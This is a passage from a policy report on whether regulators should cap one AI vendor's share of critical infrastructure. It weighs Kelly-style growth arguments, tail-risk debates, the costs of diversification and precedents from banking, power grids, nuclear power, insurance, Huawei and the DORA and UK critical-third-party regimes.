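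Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption about utility that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, and that this hurt grows without limit as they approach having nothing. The harm from worse outcomes can then grow faster than their probability shrinks, which makes the expected harm infinite. Under this result, which he called the dismal theorem, a society would give up almost everything to avoid the risk, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

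William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) sets out in more detail. The theorem requires that people find the approach to zero consumption infinitely bad, which would commit them to spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit. It also requires that the uncertain quantity have no upper limit. If physics limits how much the climate can warm, the expected loss is no longer infinite.

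Nordhaus also shows that a heavy tail alone is not enough for the theorem to hold. In a simplified version, risk aversion must also be greater than one plus the tail index. He measured falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found a tail index of about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 per cent, and about 2.4 for the very largest. With an index of 3, risk aversion would have to be above 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. A Kelly bettor has logarithmic utility, which means a risk aversion of 1, and so never meets the condition in this version. But Nordhaus's data come from disasters that countries have already been through, and Weitzman was concerned with disasters outside all experience.

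In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered the first version of the reply. He accepted that an upper limit removes the infinity, but said the result then depends on where the economist puts the limit. He also doubted that people could wait to see how bad the problem was and then change course. Waiting works for pollution that clears quickly, but about 70 per cent of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after ten years and about 20 per cent after a thousand.

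The base example supports part of each position. When p is 2 per cent and every failure destroys 60 per cent of the exposed value, the best share is 97 per cent. If one failure in ten instead destroys all of it, which would happen about once in 500 years, the best share falls to 77 per cent. If that rare failure destroys 90 per cent, the best share is 83 per cent. The cap therefore depends on a guess about something nobody has seen, as Weitzman warned, but it does not fall to zero. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance, meaning that extreme events affect the best policy but there is still a definite best policy.

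Waiting to learn more is also easier with AI than with carbon dioxide as long as operators can still work without the model, because they can stop using it within a day.

### Whether a cap this sensitive can be principled

After three years without a failure, the chance of failure, p, could still be anywhere from almost zero to 63 per cent. Two regulators could therefore apply the Kelly criterion to the same record in good faith, and one could choose full deployment while the other banned the model. The criterion is a principled way to turn a known p into a share, but it cannot do this for a new AI model whose p nobody knows.

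The survival limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on p, and in the example it is 25 per cent whatever the value of p. Estimates of its two inputs, the greatest loss the sector can survive and the loss fraction, can also be badly wrong. But both inputs concern what happens after a failure, so engineers can study them now by switching the model off in a drill and seeing which services stop.

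A regulator still has to decide whether a ruinous failure is likely enough to justify a limit at all. This is easier than choosing between 2 and 4 per cent, because the regulator only has to judge whether p, the annual chance of such a failure, might exceed a very low level, such as one in 3,000. A vendor that wanted an exemption could not prove from its record that p was lower. It would do better to show that a failure would do less damage, for example because its customers can switch to a tested fallback within minutes.

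## What a cap costs in lost growth and reliability

A cap causes losses every year, even if no failure ever occurs. Operators presumably chose the leading model because it served them best, so most of those that have to leave it will end up with something worse or more expensive. How much they lose depends mainly on what replaces it.

### The cost formula

When work moves to another vendor, the yearly cost is the difference between the two models' yearly gains, multiplied by the share that moves:

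cost = (b₁ − b₂) × share moved

Suppose the leader adds 3 per cent a year to the value of the services that use it, and the runner-up adds 2.5 per cent. If the leader runs a whole sector and a 60 per cent cap moves the other 40 per cent to the runner-up, the sector loses 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 per cent of its value a year. If that 40 per cent went back to working without AI, the sector would lose 3 × 0.4, or 1.2 per cent a year. After 30 years without a failure, the sector would be about 6 per cent smaller than with no cap if that 40 per cent used the runner-up, and 30 per cent smaller if it used no AI.

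These losses are for years without failures. When we include failures, a limit on AI's total share reduces growth by less, because growth hardly changes with that share near the Kelly optimum and falls beyond it.

Tighter caps shift more work to weaker models. If a third vendor gains 2 per cent and a fourth 1.5 per cent, the loss is 0.4 per cent a year under a 40 per cent cap and 0.75 per cent under a 25 per cent cap.

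The loss also depends on which operators move. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2 points for half of the sector and 0.8 points for the other half. If 40 per cent of the sector moves, the sector loses 0.08 per cent a year if all of those operators come from the first half, and 0.32 per cent if they all come from the second. A regulator may not know how much each operator would lose, but the operators do, so the regulator could auction the right to use the leader so that those with the most to lose keep it.

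### How far apart the leading vendors are

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine sets of tasks into an Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second when it launched in November, with about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If gains were proportional to scores, which nobody has shown, moving 40 per cent of a sector from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's would cost about 0.06 per cent a year.

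The gap between the top two vendors on Artificial Analysis's index has been small for months, although the index has changed. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's best model was one point behind Anthropic's at roughly a third of the cost per task. In September, it found the two companies tied.

The gap to other vendors is wider and less stable. In late October, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five places. Google's best model was eight points behind the leader, and the best open-weight model was 12 points behind. By mid-November, Google was five points behind. A 50 per cent cap requires only two good vendors, but a 25 per cent cap requires four, and the fourth may be much weaker than the first.

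The best model, Fable 5.2, is also among the most expensive and slowest. At its highest setting, it costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per index task. A grid operator that has to respond within seconds would use a faster model, and the ranking of fast models may be different.

The ranking of models also varies with the work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, but reports that it is bad at software engineering. The 11 fields don't include running a power grid or a hospital. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. A regulator would need to measure the gap between models on the operators' own work before estimating how much growth and reliability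 a cap would sacrifice.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Under a sector-wide cap, each operator can still run a single model. Half of the hospitals could use one vendor and half another, and each hospital would have to connect, test and learn only one system. But a hospital that wanted to switch quickly when its vendor failed would need both systems. It would have to test both after every update and keep staff who knew both.

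Most of these costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small operator's gains from AI. If a second system costs £2 million a year, a grid operator that gains £200 million a year from AI would lose 1 per cent of that gain, while a water company that gains £4 million would lose half.

More systems also mean more settings to get wrong. Birman's *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture* reports on a workshop which concluded that a monoculture is an effective defence against attacks on badly configured systems but amplifies attacks on flaws in the technology itself. Many copies of one program could also watch for flaws together and warn the rest, as Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose in *Application Communities*. A vendor with 30 per cent of a sector would still have enough copies to do this, so a moderate cap would lose little of that benefit.

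Software diversity can give attackers more ways in. *Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005), a blog post about the security researcher Dan Geer's case for diverse software, describes an objection from Halvar Flake, who writes attack code. In his scenario, a few computers in an organisation hold copies of a file that a thief wants. Suppose those computers run two operating systems, and the thief has a 10 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in each. The chance of theft is then 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if they all ran one system. However, the chance that an attacker can disable every computer falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The post's author doubts that the scenario fits the usual debate about monoculture. A regulator worried about blackouts would care more about the risk of losing every computer, while a hospital worried about patient records would have reason to care about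 the risk of theft.

The 1 per cent figure depends on the two systems having no flaws in common. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined 18 years of data on 11 operating systems and found that several combinations shared few vulnerabilities. The assumption is therefore sometimes close to true, but an operator has to choose the combination carefully.

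### A less reliable second model

The model that takes over the work may also fail more often. In the table, the leader gains 3 per cent a year and fails in 3 per cent of years. A failure destroys 60 per cent of the exposed value. The runner-up gains 2.5 per cent a year and takes 40 per cent of the sector. A shared shock hits both vendors in 0.3 per cent of years, and their other failures are independent.

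| Arrangement | Growth rate | Yearly chance of losing over 15% | Yearly chance of losing over 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader runs everything | 0.12% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Split, runner-up fails in 3% of years | 0.47% | 5.6% | 0.37% |
| Split, runner-up fails in 4% of years | 0.19% | 6.6% | 0.40% |
| Split, runner-up fails in 5% of years | −0.10% | 7.6% | 0.43% |

If the two models are equally reliable, splitting the work raises the growth rate by 0.35 points, even though the runner-up yields smaller gains. The benefit disappears when the runner-up's failure probability reaches about 4.2 per cent. A regulator could hardly tell 3 per cent from 4.2 per cent using a few years of records, so it might unknowingly impose a split that lowers growth.

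A risk-neutral government would reject the split between two models because it lowers the average yearly gain from 1.11 to 0.92 per cent, even when both models are equally reliable.

Splitting a sector between two vendors can raise or lower its chance of ruin, depending on how large a loss it can survive. If it can survive losing 40 per cent, the split cuts the chance of ruin to about an eighth, even if the second model is somewhat worse. If it can survive losing only 15 per cent, either vendor's failure would ruin it, so the split roughly doubles the chance of ruin, which means a cap that is too loose can be worse than no cap.

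### Repair queues and software diversity

*Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) studies a similar choice for a firm that can run one software package on its whole network or divide the network between two. Using one package makes the computers more compatible, but one attack can then disable many of them. Failed computers wait in a queue for repair, so downtime depends on how many fail together. The firm can spend money on preventing attacks, diversity or repair staff.

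A small example shows why the repair queue matters. Ten sites run package A, one attack a year disables all ten, and a crew repairs one site a day. The first site is down for one day and the last for ten, for a total of 55 site-days of downtime. In a second case, five of the sites run package B instead, which also suffers one attack a year, and a fifth of the attacks on each package work on both. An attack on one package alone causes 15 site-days of downtime, and a common attack still causes 55. The yearly average is 0.8 × 15 + 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 55, or 35 site-days. There are still ten site failures a year on average, but the sites spend less time waiting for the crew.

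*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, an earlier version of the paper, points out that diversity reduces both the expected loss and the variation in losses, so even a risk-neutral firm may want it. This makes diversity more attractive than it is in ordinary insurance, where spreading a risk reduces the variation but leaves the average loss unchanged.

Chen and colleagues prove that anyone averse to risk should prefer a network split between two software packages to one that runs a single package, if the two attract attacks at comparable rates. More shared vulnerabilities make failures more correlated. In one example, splitting the network between packages A and B causes more downtime than using A alone once B suffers more than about 2.3 times as many attacks as A. The model links attack rates to market share, which may favour a less popular second vendor.

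The result applies to AI only where repairs form a queue. If a vendor restores a hosted model from its own data centre, all its customers may get it back at the same time. If a faulty model has damaged equipment at hundreds of substations, crews will have to repair them one by one, and a cap would shorten the wait.

### When sharing the better model lowers quality

A cap may cause no loss even in years without a failure. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left.

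If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the second name on a list whose errors already affected the first hire. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it gets an independent ranking and can often hire that evaluator's first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is some level of the algorithm's accuracy at which each firm does better using it whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if both used people.

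One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is on average better than the second name on that list. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking.

The loss from sharing an algorithm is small in their examples. In one case with three candidates, the people hired are worth about 4 per cent less in total than they would be with human evaluators. In a case with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, sharing it is better, and in one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves for a broader version of the hiring problem that the firms' own choices achieve at least half of the best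 possible total value, provided that no candidate has negative value and the rankings are more often right than wrong about any pair.

The result matters for operators that compete for the same things, such as hospitals recruiting nurses or utilities choosing contractors. It matters little for two grid operators that each balance their own region, because neither takes anything from the other by making the same decision. A cap would also replace the algorithm with another AI model, not an independent person, and the two models may make many of the same mistakes.

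### Growth against disaster

Economists have also asked how much risk of disaster society should accept for faster growth from AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction, and society chooses how long to run it. Society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts this ratio at about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer.

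With logarithmic utility, the ratio reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by only 57 per cent and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, growth divided by risk is 5, already below the present ratio, so society should never start.

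Jones and a Kelly bettor both use logarithmic utility, but only Jones would accept any chance of losing everything. He sets the utility of death at zero and gives life a finite value, so a large enough gain can outweigh the risk. A regulator who adopts logarithmic utility therefore still has to decide how bad ruin is.

In Jones's model, longer lives justify accepting more risk than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. With a risk aversion of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for faster growth alone, and up to 29 per cent if AI also halves the death rate. A cap that slowed AI in medicine could therefore do much more harm than its effect on income suggests. Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, and notes that waiting for safer AI might be better than either using it now or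 stopping.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers that kind of delay. In its model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the danger exists. If the initial chance is 20 per cent, and a real danger would take 20 years on average to appear, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

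The best policy is to adopt the technology first where it would do the least damage and to add other sectors as confidence grows. In the paper's example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's output grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when misused, and because most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices little.

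For critical infrastructure, this model supports a limit on AI's total share that rises over time, but it doesn't cover how to divide that share among vendors. It also gives operators a reason to keep their manual skills, because the expected loss from a disaster is proportional to the chance that a sector cannot switch back. Halving that chance would justify earlier adoption. The example's dates deserve less weight than its logic, since Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology, but small trials might reveal problems sooner.

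### Rivals without a cap

The most common objection to a cap is that some other countries will not have one. A bank that has to use the second-best model may lose customers to a foreign bank that uses the best one, and a country with a cap may grow more slowly than a country without one.

The disadvantage is small for the gaps in the example. If critical infrastructure makes up a tenth of the economy, a cost of 0.2 per cent of its value is 0.02 per cent of the economy. Vendors also overtake one another quickly, and a country whose operators can already use two may find it easier to switch to the next leader than a country that depends on one.

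Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a risky technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage it may do. An uncapped bank has a competitive edge partly because it keeps its extra profit in good years, while its customers and the government bear much of the cost of a failure. A cap that applies to every bank in the market, including foreign ones, removes that edge.

The reply is less convincing for countries. A country without a cap loses more when its vendor fails, but it may well go 30 years without a failure. It would then be ahead of countries with a cap, and its politicians would probably attribute the lead to their own good judgement.

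The objection to a cap is strongest where a weaker model would lose to a stronger one, as in cyber defence. If attackers use the best model available, a power company that defends itself with a weaker one may be easier to break into. A regulator could let every operator use the best model for cyber defence and cap only the models that control equipment. But operators would then all depend on the same defensive model, so it should not be able to shut the equipment down.

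### Fallbacks, isolation and staged updates

A cap is one of several measures that can reduce the damage from a common shock. One way to compare them is to divide each measure's yearly cost by how much it reduces average damage in the worst 1 per cent of years. The table's baseline is a sector in which the leader runs everything. The costs and effects of the fallback, isolation and staged updates are invented for illustration.

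| Measure | Yearly cost | Average damage in worst 1% of years | Cost per ten points avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% | – |
| 60% cap, the rest moves to the runner-up | 0.20% | 45% | 0.13% |
| 60% cap, the rest works without AI | 1.20% | 36% | 0.50% |
| Fallback that halves the damage | 0.30% | 30% | 0.10% |
| Isolation that cuts the damage by a quarter | 0.10% | 45% | 0.07% |
| Staged updates | 0.05% | 60% | No reduction |

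The fallback is better value than moving work to the runner-up if it costs less than 0.4 per cent a year. Isolation means barriers that stop a failure from damaging services that do not use the model. The example assumes these barriers are cheap, but they could be very expensive in a grid whose parts depend on each other.

Staged updates are probably the best value of all the options, even though they look useless by this measure. Suppose that 40 per cent of common shocks are bad updates and that staging limits each to a tenth of the customers. Staging then cuts average annual damage from 1.8 to about 1.15 per cent of the sector's value, at a cost of 0.05 per cent. The worst 1 per cent of years do not improve, because outages and attacks still hit the whole sector in 1.8 per cent of years. A regulator should therefore require staging to reduce average losses, but should not rely on it to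 prevent ruin.

Another option is to make whoever causes the damage pay for it. The economist Gans finds that liability works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. Liability lets operators decide which precautions are worth their cost. But a vendor that caused a month-long national blackout would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so liability is the weakest deterrent for the failures that a cap is meant to prevent. Acemoglu and Lensman favour a tax that varies by sector and is paid before any disaster. This avoids the bankruptcy problem but requires the government to estimate the damage in advance.

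Each measure reduces the damage left for the others to prevent. Once the fallback has halved the damage, the cap prevents only 7.5 more points of it for the same 0.2 per cent a year, so its cost per point doubles. Those points can still be the most valuable. Suppose the sector can survive a loss of up to 25 per cent. A failure of the leader destroys 30 per cent with the fallback alone and 36 per cent with the cap alone, so the yearly chance of ruin is 3 per cent either way. With both measures, it destroys 18 per cent, and the sector is ruined only if both vendors fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.37 per cent.

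## Limits in other industries and proposals for AI

A cap on one supplier's share of critical infrastructure was first proposed more than twenty years ago, for Microsoft Windows. No government adopted it, but banks, grid operators and insurers have worked under related limits for decades. Most of these limits restrict the damage one failure can cause rather than market share.

### Fifty per cent of a critical industry

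*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger, Schneier and colleagues, 2003) warned that the dominance of Windows, which then ran more than 90 per cent of desktop computers, endangered national security. It proposed that no operating system should run more than half of the computers in any critical industry. This limit, a round number, ensures that some computers keep working if a flaw disables one system, but a bank or a power company might not be able to operate with only those.

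In simulations by Sean Gorman of George Mason University, damage worsened sharply once a single platform reached 43 per cent of the connected computers, according to Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope*. Of the laptops Geer saw at security conferences, about 30 per cent were Apple machines and 35 per cent ran Linux, which left about 35 per cent for Windows. No system reached 43 per cent, and he put the chance of a cascade of infections among the laptops at roughly zero.

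A threshold of this kind depends on the worm's branching ratio, the average number of other computers that each infected computer infects. If the ratio is B when every computer runs the same system, it is Bf when only a fraction f do, so the threshold for f is 1/B. The threshold is 43 per cent if B is about 2.3, but 10 per cent if B is 10. Gorman's simulation was more detailed, but his figure also depends on the network and the worm he assumed. It does not apply to a bad update, which reaches every copy without spreading from one computer to another.

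Geer used the threshold to argue for diversity. But according to a summary by OODA Loop, simulations by researchers at the same university showed that an attack on Windows was unlikely to cause a catastrophic failure of the internet, and the researchers judged that Microsoft's dominance did not threaten national security.

Neither figure became policy. After the 2003 report appeared, Geer lost his job at @stake, a consulting company that did business with Microsoft. Ten days after publication, members of Congress questioned the Department of Homeland Security's chief information officer about monoculture, but the department ended up with more than 200,000 desktops, all running Microsoft software. Geer thought companies stayed with Windows because they had already spent so much on it.

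Microsoft also found a remedy that did not require anyone to switch. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes the company's announcement in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code to better resist worms and viruses. An attack that relied on finding a piece of code in a particular place would then fail on many copies. AI vendors may find this harder to imitate, since researchers who changed the prompt on programming tasks barely reduced the overlap in failures.

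In *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, Rosenzweig (2021) complained that US agencies still embraced a monoculture in communications and collaboration software. He considered the risk manageable for most systems but not for the government's.

### Loans to one borrower

Johnson Matthey Bankers, a London bank, collapsed in 1984 after lending more than its capital to two borrowers. International rules now limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25 per cent of its core capital (the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses first). Two borrowers count as one if one controls the other, or if the failure of one would probably cause the other to fail. The limit is 15 per cent when one of the world's largest banks lends to another, because the failure of either would do more damage.

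The stated purpose of the limit is to let a bank survive the sudden failure of any one borrower. A rough calculation suggests that limiting a bank's exposure to each borrower to 25 per cent of its core capital achieves this. The rules require core capital of at least 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank with exactly 8.5 per cent would still have about 6.4 per cent after losing a quarter of its core capital. If two such borrowers failed together, it would have about 4.3 per cent, which is below the minimum.

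However, the European Community chose 25 per cent in a 1992 directive, long before that buffer existed. The number is a convention that happens to fit a survival limit, which is the largest share whose failure the system can survive.

Exemptions have made the limit less effective. European rules exempted the bonds of European governments, which regulators treated as safe. Cypriot banks bought large amounts of Greek debt and lost more than €4 billion when Greece restructured it in 2012. Cyprus needed an international rescue the following year.

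### The largest unit on a power grid

Supply and demand on a power grid must match from second to second, so the operator keeps reserves that can replace a failed power station almost at once. The usual rule is to hold enough to cover the largest single loss. In continental Europe, operators together hold 3,000 megawatts of the fastest reserve, enough to replace two of the largest nuclear reactors.

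This is almost purely a survival limit, because it does not depend on how often a power station fails. The operator can meet it either by limiting the size of the largest unit or by holding more reserve. Britain chose to hold more reserve in 2014, when it raised the largest loss its grid must withstand from 1,320 to 1,800 megawatts to allow bigger reactors.

A reserve sized for the largest single failure can fall short when several failures happen together. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British transmission line, and an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired station both cut out soon after, along with many small generators. The grid lost almost 1,900 megawatts and had about 1,000 in reserve. Automatic equipment disconnected about 1.1 million customers to protect the rest of the system, and power returned within an hour. Rail passengers waited much longer because dozens of trains of one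 design had shut themselves down, and some needed a technician to restart them.

A reserve of generating capacity also protects only against a shortage of power. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 began with excessive voltage, which spare power stations do not necessarily fix. An AI cap could have the same gap if the regulator set it with outages in mind and a model instead sent wrong commands.

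### France's standard reactors

France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, and before 2024 all of it came from 56 reactors built to a few standard designs. Standardisation made the reactors cheaper to build and let engineers apply lessons from one site to the others. No rule limited the share of the supply that could come from one design.

In late 2021, the French state-owned utility EDF found corrosion cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of a reactor at Civaux. It shut down all four reactors of that type, then found cracks in reactors of a related design. The 16 reactors most at risk made up about 35 per cent of France's nuclear capacity. At one point in 2022, more than half of all French reactors were offline, partly for the corrosion and partly for ordinary maintenance, some of which the pandemic had delayed. Nuclear output fell by 23 per cent that year, and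 France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time since 1980.

France avoided blackouts because it could buy power from its neighbours, burn gas and ask people to use less electricity. EDF could also choose when to shut many of the reactors for inspection. A fault that stopped all 16 on the same winter evening would have been much harder to manage.

France did have another kind of share limit, a 2015 law that aimed to reduce nuclear power to 50 per cent of electricity by 2025. The figure came from François Hollande's presidential campaign. Parliament moved the date to 2035 and then abolished the target in 2023, only months after the corrosion crisis. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce, and the government wanted more reactors. The target also applied to nuclear power as a whole, so it would not have made reactor designs more varied.

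### Insurers and the worst year in 200

Insurers limit their losses from any one event by capping the payout on each policy, restricting how many buildings they cover in one area, and paying reinsurers to take losses above a certain level. Many learned to do this after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and bankrupted at least eleven insurers that had covered too many homes along the same coast.

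European law sets an overall standard for insurers, which must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The rule applies ruin theory, which explains how to calculate the capital, but regulators chose the one-in-200 figure by judgement. A 0.5 per cent chance of failure each year amounts to a 14 per cent chance over 30 years. A society can tolerate that for one insurer because others can take over its customers, but it would be a high risk to accept for a whole power grid.

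### Britain's 35 per cent for Huawei

The closest precedent for an AI cap comes from telecommunications. In January 2020, the British government limited "high-risk vendors", which in practice meant the Chinese company Huawei, to 35 per cent of the outer parts of new 5G and full-fibre networks. It barred them from the core, which controls the rest. Officials said the cap balanced the risk from Huawei against the risk of having too few suppliers. Three companies sold most of the equipment, so a cap slightly above one-third left all of them in the market.

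Operators had three years to comply with Britain's cap on Huawei equipment, and BT, the largest of them, expected to spend £500 million doing so. The cap lasted less than six months. After the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips, British officials decided that they could no longer vouch for its equipment, and in July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove it from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

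The ban removed the risk from Huawei but increased the risk of relying too heavily on one of the remaining suppliers. If Ericsson and Nokia supply nearly everything, at least one of them must have close to half of the market or more, well above the 35 per cent that the government had just considered prudent for Huawei. That limit had never applied to Ericsson or Nokia, because it was a judgement about how far to trust Huawei, not a general rule about concentration.

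### Where the numbers came from

| Limit | What it restricts | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Geer and colleagues, 50% | One operating system's share of a critical industry | Round number |
| Gorman, 43% | One platform's share of connected computers | Simulated point at which infections spread widely |
| Bank lending, 25% of core capital | Exposure to one group of borrowers | Convention with a survival purpose |
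| Grid reserve | The largest single loss of power | Survival limit |
| France, 50% | Nuclear power's share of electricity | Election promise |
| Insurers, 1 year in 200 | The yearly chance of ruin | Ruin theory, with a level chosen by judgement |
| Huawei, 35% | One vendor's share of new networks | Judgement in a market with three suppliers |

None of these numbers comes from a growth calculation such as the Kelly criterion, probably because that would require the probability of failure, while a grid operator needs to know only the size of its largest power station. The limits that have lasted are also the ones that an organisation can check using its own records. Banks have records of their loans and grid operators of their power stations, but Geer's cap would have required someone to count an entire industry's computers.

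### Rules on suppliers to banks

Financial regulators have gone furthest in dealing with shared technology suppliers. The European Union (2022) considered but rejected a cap in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It chose a flexible and gradual approach because, according to the act's preamble, "rigid caps or strict limitations" might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract.

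DORA instead requires each bank or insurer to examine its own dependence. Before signing a contract, the firm has to assess whether the contract would add to concentration risk, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* sets out. It also needs a tested plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. These duties don't prevent many firms from each reasonably choosing the same supplier.

The act deals with the combined result through oversight. Firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and the three European supervisory authorities collected these registers as the first step in deciding which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers.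 It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Orange, but no company whose main business is building AI models.

Supervisors can inspect these suppliers, make recommendations and impose daily fines on those that do not cooperate. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of a supplier. That power could reduce a supplier's share, but no particular share triggers it.

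Britain built a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that, without more direct oversight, growing reliance on a few providers of cloud and other services could threaten financial stability, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

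None of the nine designated companies is a dedicated AI laboratory, although Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended earlier in the year that the government designate both AI and cloud providers (Financial Institutions News, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). Google and Microsoft sell AI models, but the regulators oversee only the specific services they consider systemic, so designating a company does not necessarily bring its models under supervision.

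A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. The regulators can demand information, test resilience and make binding rules. Banks and insurers remain responsible for their own contingency plans, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) points out. The British regime, like DORA, does not cap a supplier's share, so one cloud company could serve every bank in the country and still comply.

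Oversight makes a supplier less likely to fail and may shorten any failure, whatever the supplier's share. It could also increase concentration. WatersTechnology's *Dora technical standards shoot for break in the clouds* reports that some experts expected DORA to worsen dependence on a few cloud companies. This might happen if only the largest suppliers can afford to meet the requirements and banks regard an officially supervised supplier as the safest choice.

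Both regimes were also designed mainly for outages. British firms must decide how long each important service can be down before the harm becomes intolerable. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a lending model that answers every application on time but becomes less accurate as the bank moves into a new market. The service never stops, so the firm records no breach. The paper proposes that firms set a tolerable level of error as well as a tolerable length of outage, rehearse a fallback for each critical AI service, and manage their total dependence on each model provider.

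### Proposals for AI

Nagaraj and Lee, the Federal Reserve economists who calculated a minimum loss for agents that share a model, come closest to recommending a cap. They conclude that monitoring cannot eliminate this minimum loss and that governments have to limit shared dependence on any one foundation model before problems occur. Their argument is about irreversible harm. If a model sends a command that wrecks a transformer, even an excellent monitor cannot prevent the damage by noticing the command a second later.

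They also explain why operators would not fix the problem themselves. Each operator pays the full cost of its own precautions, but part of the benefit goes to others a failure would otherwise spread to. Operators therefore spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the number of others they could affect.

The paper does not give a percentage, and a cap is only one way to follow its advice. Another is to remove the most dangerous powers from the model. If no AI agent can disconnect a substation without a physical switch that a person controls, a flaw in the model cannot disconnect every substation at once, even if the model runs all of them.

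Leytes (2026) writes in *Cyber-Financial Contagion* that limits on vendor concentration, similar to those on bank lending, are "worth serious study". The paper simulates 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, linked by about 2,500 service contracts and 1,400 loans between banks. In the simulation, an attacker compromises one vendor, the banks that use it begin to malfunction, and the damage spreads to other banks through unpaid loans and forced asset sales.

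| Vendors compromised | Banks impaired at the peak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| Two of the most critical | 187 | $3,021 billion |
| One of middling importance | 71 | $194 billion |
| Ten of low importance | About 27 | Almost nothing |

In Leytes's simulation, the most connected vendor serves 194 of the 220 banks. Leytes concludes that concentration causes extreme losses and that the number of compromised vendors matters much less. But the banks, vendors and contracts are all synthetic, and Leytes warns against reading the results as a forecast. The simulation also does not test a cap.

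Its assumptions might even make a cap look harmful. At each step, an infected vendor has a 10 per cent chance of infecting any other vendor that serves one of the same banks. An attack that begins at one of the most critical vendors reaches 43 of the 60 vendors at its peak. If a cap led each bank to use more vendors, there would be more of these links and the infection could spread further. Real vendors may not infect each other so easily, since two companies with a common customer need not have any technical connection.

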